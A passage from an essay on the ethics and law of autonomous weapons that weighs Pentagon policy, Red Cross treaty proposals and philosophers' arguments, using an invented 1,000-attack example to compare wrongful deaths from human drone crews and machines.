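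Nobody in the school could have objected, because nobody there knew it was on a target list. The analyst's note was the closest thing to an objection on their behalf. In a July letter, US senator Tim Kaine asked the Pentagon which formal procedures exist for reviewing a target once somebody has raised a concern (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026). Any referral from a trench would need a similar procedure, or the person deciding might never read the carrier's story.

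Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said that AI that copies existing practice can speed up such errors, and that armies rarely ask for features that would prevent harm to civilians. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has since tightened its procedures and begun using AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. That may catch more outdated records, as long as commanders cannot dismiss the new warnings as they did the old ones.

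### What the rules require

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, as A News notes, but neither they nor American policy requires a human to approve each attack. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some commentators read the 2012 version as a ban on using such weapons to kill people, Sparrow notes, but it allowed exceptions with those officials' approval.

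The directive requires something like a referral in one situation. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must break off or get further instructions from its operator. The duty depends on those limits, so if a man pleaded with a drone that could complete its attack within them, the directive would not require the drone to consult anyone.

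The Red Cross goes much further. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that includes its proposed ban on targeting people, prohibits autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and restricts the rest. It has proposed restrictions on what these weapons target and on where and for how long they are used, and that a human should be able to supervise them and switch them off in time. If states adopted the ban on targeting people, no army could lawfully set an autonomous drone to hunt the three men in the trench. A human would have to choose them as targets, but the ban would not require that person to turn on the sound, look at their faces or consider what they said.

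States have not agreed to any of this. In Geneva in November 2026, they decided to develop an instrument within two years, and a group of government experts will recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most countries wanted binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them. The Red Cross regretted the outcome and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before.

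Outside war, some people already have a right to the human review that the man in the trench would need. Under European data protection law, someone whom a bank's software turns down for a loan can generally demand that a person look at the decision, give his own side, and contest it. Neither the American directive nor the Red Cross proposal gives the target of a weapon a comparable right, and the Geneva mandate does not require the experts to create one. The closest existing protection is the duty to verify targets. It may entitle the carrier to be asked who he is, but it gives the begging soldier no way to call for a human.

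## Fewer wrongful deaths against the loss of a hearing

A machine that ignores every plea and never refers one to a human might still kill fewer people by mistake than soldiers do. If so, an army that kept using soldiers because they can show mercy would also be accepting more mistaken killings. Civilians killed by frightened soldiers have usually had no hearing either.

### The case for the machine

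Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), calls being human "the weakest point in the kill chain". A robot can hold fire at risk to itself when a soldier would be tempted to shoot first, and its designers need not give it fear, anger or a wish for revenge. Arkin also expects it to have better sensors and to combine more reports than a person can in the time available. Robots need not share the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which Arkin connects with the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He thinks there might even be a moral imperative to use robots if they came to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

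Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban* (2022), describe a mistake of the kind Arkin has in mind. American soldiers in Afghanistan saw people in a field in an area where the enemy had attacked before. The soldiers took them for men because they wore no headscarves, and took their sickles for guns. They were women and girls cutting grass and carrying it in their headscarves. The soldiers killed one and injured four. In one experiment, people holding a gun were more likely to see a gun in someone else's hands, and a machine would have no such bias. Trabucco and Heller conclude that if machines ever obey the law better than soldiers, a ban would mean preferring "more death to less death" just because humans do the killing.

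The philosopher Erich Riesen sets a lower standard for the machine. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), he argues that it need only match the average drone crew. He holds that an army should not expose its own people to unnecessary danger, including psychological harm and guilt. If a machine kills a civilian by mistake, the companies, officials and commanders behind it share the blame, so no young pilot has to carry it alone. The machine can also use nonlethal force where a soldier would have to shoot to protect himself. Riesen calls these strong reasons but does not give an overall verdict.

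In *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?* (2017), Burri defends a more limited use. She argues that the machine needs no moral sophistication if a conscientious commander sends it only where it can recognise people whom it is permissible to kill. But she also writes, in a passage quoted in Arandjelović's *A case for “killer robots”* (2023), that when a soldier on the just side runs very little risk, the morally best killing is one in which he feels the weight of the decision and kills with empathy. Riesen sees it as a benefit of these weapons that fewer people would feel that weight.

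### What anyone has measured

Arkin had tested his prototype only in simulation. He expected machines to outperform soldiers, but not soon or easily, and at first only in narrow situations. He supported a moratorium until the machines met international standards. In 2022 Trabucco and Heller found that nobody had systematically compared autonomous weapons with soldiers. They proposed breaking each legal rule down into the tasks it involves and testing both weapons and soldiers on each one. In the Afghan field, these tasks included telling everyday clothes from a uniform and a sickle from a rifle.

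Most of the hard evidence they offer is about humans. Misidentification caused nearly half the civilian casualties in Afghanistan, according to a study they cite. American forces lost 35 Bradley and Abrams armoured vehicles in the 1991 Gulf War, and 27 of those were hit by their own side. Soldiers evidently make many mistakes, but it doesn't follow that a machine would have made fewer.

The weapons already in use are hard to compare with soldiers. The Harpy attacks radars, and Trabucco and Heller could not tell whether Russia's Lancet drones or Ukraine's Punishers had ever attacked without human supervision. Air defence systems have a longer record, but it includes serious errors. In 2003, an American Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the battery shot it down, killing both crew members.

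A low error rate for machines may partly reflect easier work, because commanders will probably send them first where targets are easy to recognise. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* warns against treating reliability as a simple measure. A weapon that seldom errs against tanks in a desert may do badly against men in a village, or after the enemy has learned what fools it. Better vision software makes Arkin's prediction more believable, but success at recognising clear pictures does not show that a weapon will cause few wrongful deaths.

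### A thousand attacks

In an example with invented numbers, human drone crews are sent to carry out 1,000 attacks, each on one person. They kill 60 people wrongly, some of them civilians and others soldiers who have surrendered. They spare 10 lawful targets out of mercy and kill the other 930. A machine facing the same 1,000 people kills only 20 of those 60, but it kills all 940 lawful targets.

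The machine kills 40 fewer people wrongfully than the crews do and 10 more lawfully, so 30 more people survive. Judged by these deaths alone, the crews are preferable only if killing a soldier they would have spared is more than four times as bad as a wrongful killing.

The table keeps the crews' record the same and varies the number of people whom the machine kills wrongly.

| Rule for choosing | 60 killed wrongly | 55 | 20 | 0 |
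|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest wrongful deaths, with mercy deciding ties | Crews | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Fewest deaths of any kind | Crews | Crews | Machine | Machine |
| A machine that matches the crews is better, because it spares them harm | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Never send a machine that is likely to kill innocent people | Crews | Crews | Crews | Either |
| Never let a machine decide to kill a person | Crews | Crews | Crews | Crews |

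Trabucco and Heller's phrase about more death and less death doesn't fit every column. A machine that wrongly kills 55 people obeys the law better than the crews do, but five more people die in total because it spares no lawful targets. If the crews spared 50 lawful targets instead of 10, replacing them with the machine that wrongly kills 20 people would result in 10 more deaths overall. Nobody knows how often real crews are merciful, but the drone cases that Renic collected suggest that mercy is rare.

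So far, only the ten soldiers whom the crews would have spared lose anything. On Skerker and colleagues' account, the machine also wrongs all 940 soldiers it kills. Added to the 20 other people it kills wrongly, that makes 960 wrongful deaths, against 60 for the crews. But the crews would have killed 930 of those soldiers anyway, and it would be strange to let 40 more people die wrongly to change who killed the 930.

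A critic could treat each death by machine as a smaller wrong and still add these wrongs up. If each were a twenty-third as bad as a wrongful death, 940 of them would slightly outweigh the 40 lives. It is doubtful that wrongs add up like this. Riesen defends sharing out blame by arguing that it is better for 100 people to feel one unit of pain each than for one person to feel 100, because the badness of pain grows faster than its intensity. If the same is true of wrongs, a great many small ones may never amount to 40 deaths.

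The number of attacks might not stay at 1,000 either. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, call it narrow to count only what happens on the battlefield. They expect governments that risk fewer of their own soldiers to go to war more readily, and they fear arms races and a weakening of nuclear deterrence. If the machine led to three times as many attacks, it would wrongly kill 60 people, as many as the crews do, and about three times as many soldiers as they do. Riesen replies that the same objection applies to remotely operated drones and to anything else that makes fighting safer, and that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be different. Arandjelović even expects fewer and less deadly wars. Riesen's reply is weaker for an army that replaces its infantry than for one that already fights with remote drones, whose pilots are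 fairly safe and would gain little protection from autonomy.

### Sparrow on the poor human record

Sparrow thinks that doing better than human soldiers is arguably the wrong standard when innocent lives are at stake. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters can't excuse himself by saying that other soldiers kill three. He wasn't forced to kill any, and each civilian he killed had a right to live. By the same reasoning, Sparrow thinks that sending a machine that will probably kill innocent people is defensible only if the number of civilian deaths is all that matters.

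This is right about the soldier, who could have killed none. But if the attacks are going to happen, the commander in the example must choose between an expected 60 wrongful deaths with crews and 20 with the machine. Sparrow expects perfect compliance from soldiers, but "expect" can mean "demand" or "predict". The commander can demand that his crews never kill a civilian and still predict from their record that they will.

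Sparrow could answer that the commander is more directly to blame for the machine's 20 victims, since he sent it knowing what it would do. The crews had orders not to kill innocent people, so part of the fault for the 60 is theirs. That may be true, but a commander ought to care more about whether people live than about his share of the blame. The law also supports using the machine. An attacker must take feasible precautions in choosing weapons to keep incidental harm to civilians low, and Trabucco and Heller conclude that a state with a more accurate machine would have to use it.

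The objection has more force against Riesen, who would accept a machine no better than the crews. Heyns thinks machines should face closer scrutiny than the average soldier. The people who judge soldiers are mostly other soldiers, who sympathise with them, and he sees no reason to extend that leniency to machines. He cites guidance from the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights that armies should consider new weapons technologies only if these strengthen protection of the right to life.

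### Duties above outcomes

Some opponents of autonomous weapons have prepared for the possibility that greater accuracy will weaken their case. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and Sauer warn that if a campaign objects to these weapons because they cannot tell soldiers from civilians, the weapons will become acceptable once they can. Rosert and Sauer would make human dignity the main objection. The Red Cross also accepts that objections based on the limits of technology are contingent, according to The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018).

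Heyns would reject fully autonomous weapons even if they came to save many lives. He argues that torture remains wrong even if it would save people from a bomb, and that the value of privacy limits surveillance even where more of it would make everyone safer. He also cites a German law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The Constitutional Court struck down the law in 2006, partly because of the dignity of the people on board, although the law might have saved others on the ground.

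These comparisons show that saving lives does not justify everything. But nobody is allowed to torture the prisoner or kill the passengers, whereas the enemy is allowed to kill the soldier under the drone, and the crews almost certainly would. The comparisons therefore help Heyns only if death by machine is itself a grave wrong to the soldier, which he has to establish separately.

Heyns also makes a less absolute reply. Neither humans nor machines are infallible, so people have to weigh all the advantages and drawbacks of each, including what they think a dignified life requires. This suggests a duty that gives way when keeping it would do too much harm. A doctor, for example, may break a patient's confidence to prevent a murder but not to prevent a petty theft. Someone with this view might keep the ban if crews wrongly killed 60 people and the machine 20, but lift it if the crews killed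 600. The limit is hard to place, as it is for many duties.

Amoroso and Tamburrini rank duties and outcomes more strictly, letting outcomes decide only where no duty or right applies. They think human dignity and accountability rule out weapons that kill people without adequate human control, so the difference between 60 and 20 wrongful deaths doesn't affect their judgment of those weapons. Outcomes do decide another of their examples, an unmanned submarine that trails submarines carrying nuclear missiles. It harms nobody directly, but they would forbid it because it could undermine nuclear deterrence.

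But armies also have a duty not to kill civilians. If requiring a human decision before each killing means that 40 more people die wrongly, the two duties conflict, and putting duties above outcomes does not settle which comes first. Amoroso and Tamburrini could say that an army that leaves the decision to machines itself breaches the duty to decide, while the extra deaths under human decisions are mistakes that the army tries to prevent. An army that kept human decisions would then formally breach neither duty, but 40 more people would still die wrongly.

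An army could often avoid the conflict. Heyns objects only to full autonomy, and thinks there may even be an obligation to use accurate machines that humans really control. In the example, the army could keep its crews and give the machine a veto, so that nobody is killed unless both agree. At most 20 people would then die wrongly, and the crews could still spare the ten. The veto would have to be binding, because commanders can ignore warnings, as they did before the strike on the school in Minab. The crews would also still bear the guilt and distress that Riesen wants to free them from. But the argument from fewer errors supports full autonomy only where this arrangement is impossible, such as when the enemy is jamming the radio link.

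### Choosing without knowing one's place

Another argument for the machines is that the people in danger would choose them. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's argument that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone attacks on al-Qaeda to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Civilians elsewhere might prefer autonomous weapons to soldiers. Sparrow replies that this consent is coerced. The civilians may have done nothing to bring about the war, and the attacker is in effect telling them to accept the machines or face young, badly trained and perhaps racist troops. Their choice may be rational, but it hardly justifies sending the machines.

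He is right that it doesn't justify the attack. But the civilians have not agreed to be attacked by soldiers either, and if an attack is coming, their preference is still a reason to carry it out in the way they fear less. A bank clerk who begs a robber to put the safety catch on has not consented to the robbery, but the robber treats him even worse if he refuses.

Another version of the argument relies not on consent but on what people would choose if they did not know whether they would be civilians, soldiers who surrender or soldiers who fight on. Sparrow's reply does not answer this version, because nobody coerces these imaginary people and their ignorance stops them from favouring their own group. In the example, someone who knew only that he would be one of the 1,000 would have a 1 per cent chance of surviving the crews and a 4 per cent chance of surviving the machine. If he cared only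 about survival, he would choose the machine.

A lower average risk can hide an unfair distribution. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller 2015) defends autonomous weapons by asking whether they redistribute risk fairly, rather than by adding up lives. Suppose that 3,000 civilians live in the area and, for simplicity, that everyone who dies wrongly is one of them. If the mistakes fall evenly, each civilian runs a 2 per cent risk from the crews and about 0.7 per cent from the machine. But if all 20 of the machine's victims are among the 100 people who cut grass with sickles, their risk is 20 per cent. They could reasonably refuse the machine even though it saves 40 of their neighbours. An army that wants to justify the machine by its lower death toll therefore has to find out who it kills by mistake, as well as how many.

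People who know their own position choose differently. Of the 60 people the crews kill wrongly, 40 would survive if the army sent the machine instead. A civilian such as the forced carrier gains a great deal from the machine's accuracy, even if his pleas never affect its decisions. A soldier who will never surrender gains nothing and loses the one chance in 94 that a crew would spare him.

Most soldiers do not know in advance whether they will surrender. If 15 of the 60 were soldiers who had surrendered, and the machine spared ten of them, ten soldiers would survive whether the army sent the machine or humans. If more than 15 were, soldiers as a group would do better with the machine, though different men would survive.

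A soldier who begs may have a better chance of being spared than one in 94, because a crew that watches a man plead is more likely to pity him. If 100 of the lawful targets begged, and all ten whom the crews spared were among them, each would have one chance in ten. That is worth a lot to a man in a trench, but if the army keeps its crews for every attack to preserve that chance, four people die wrongly for each man the crews spare.
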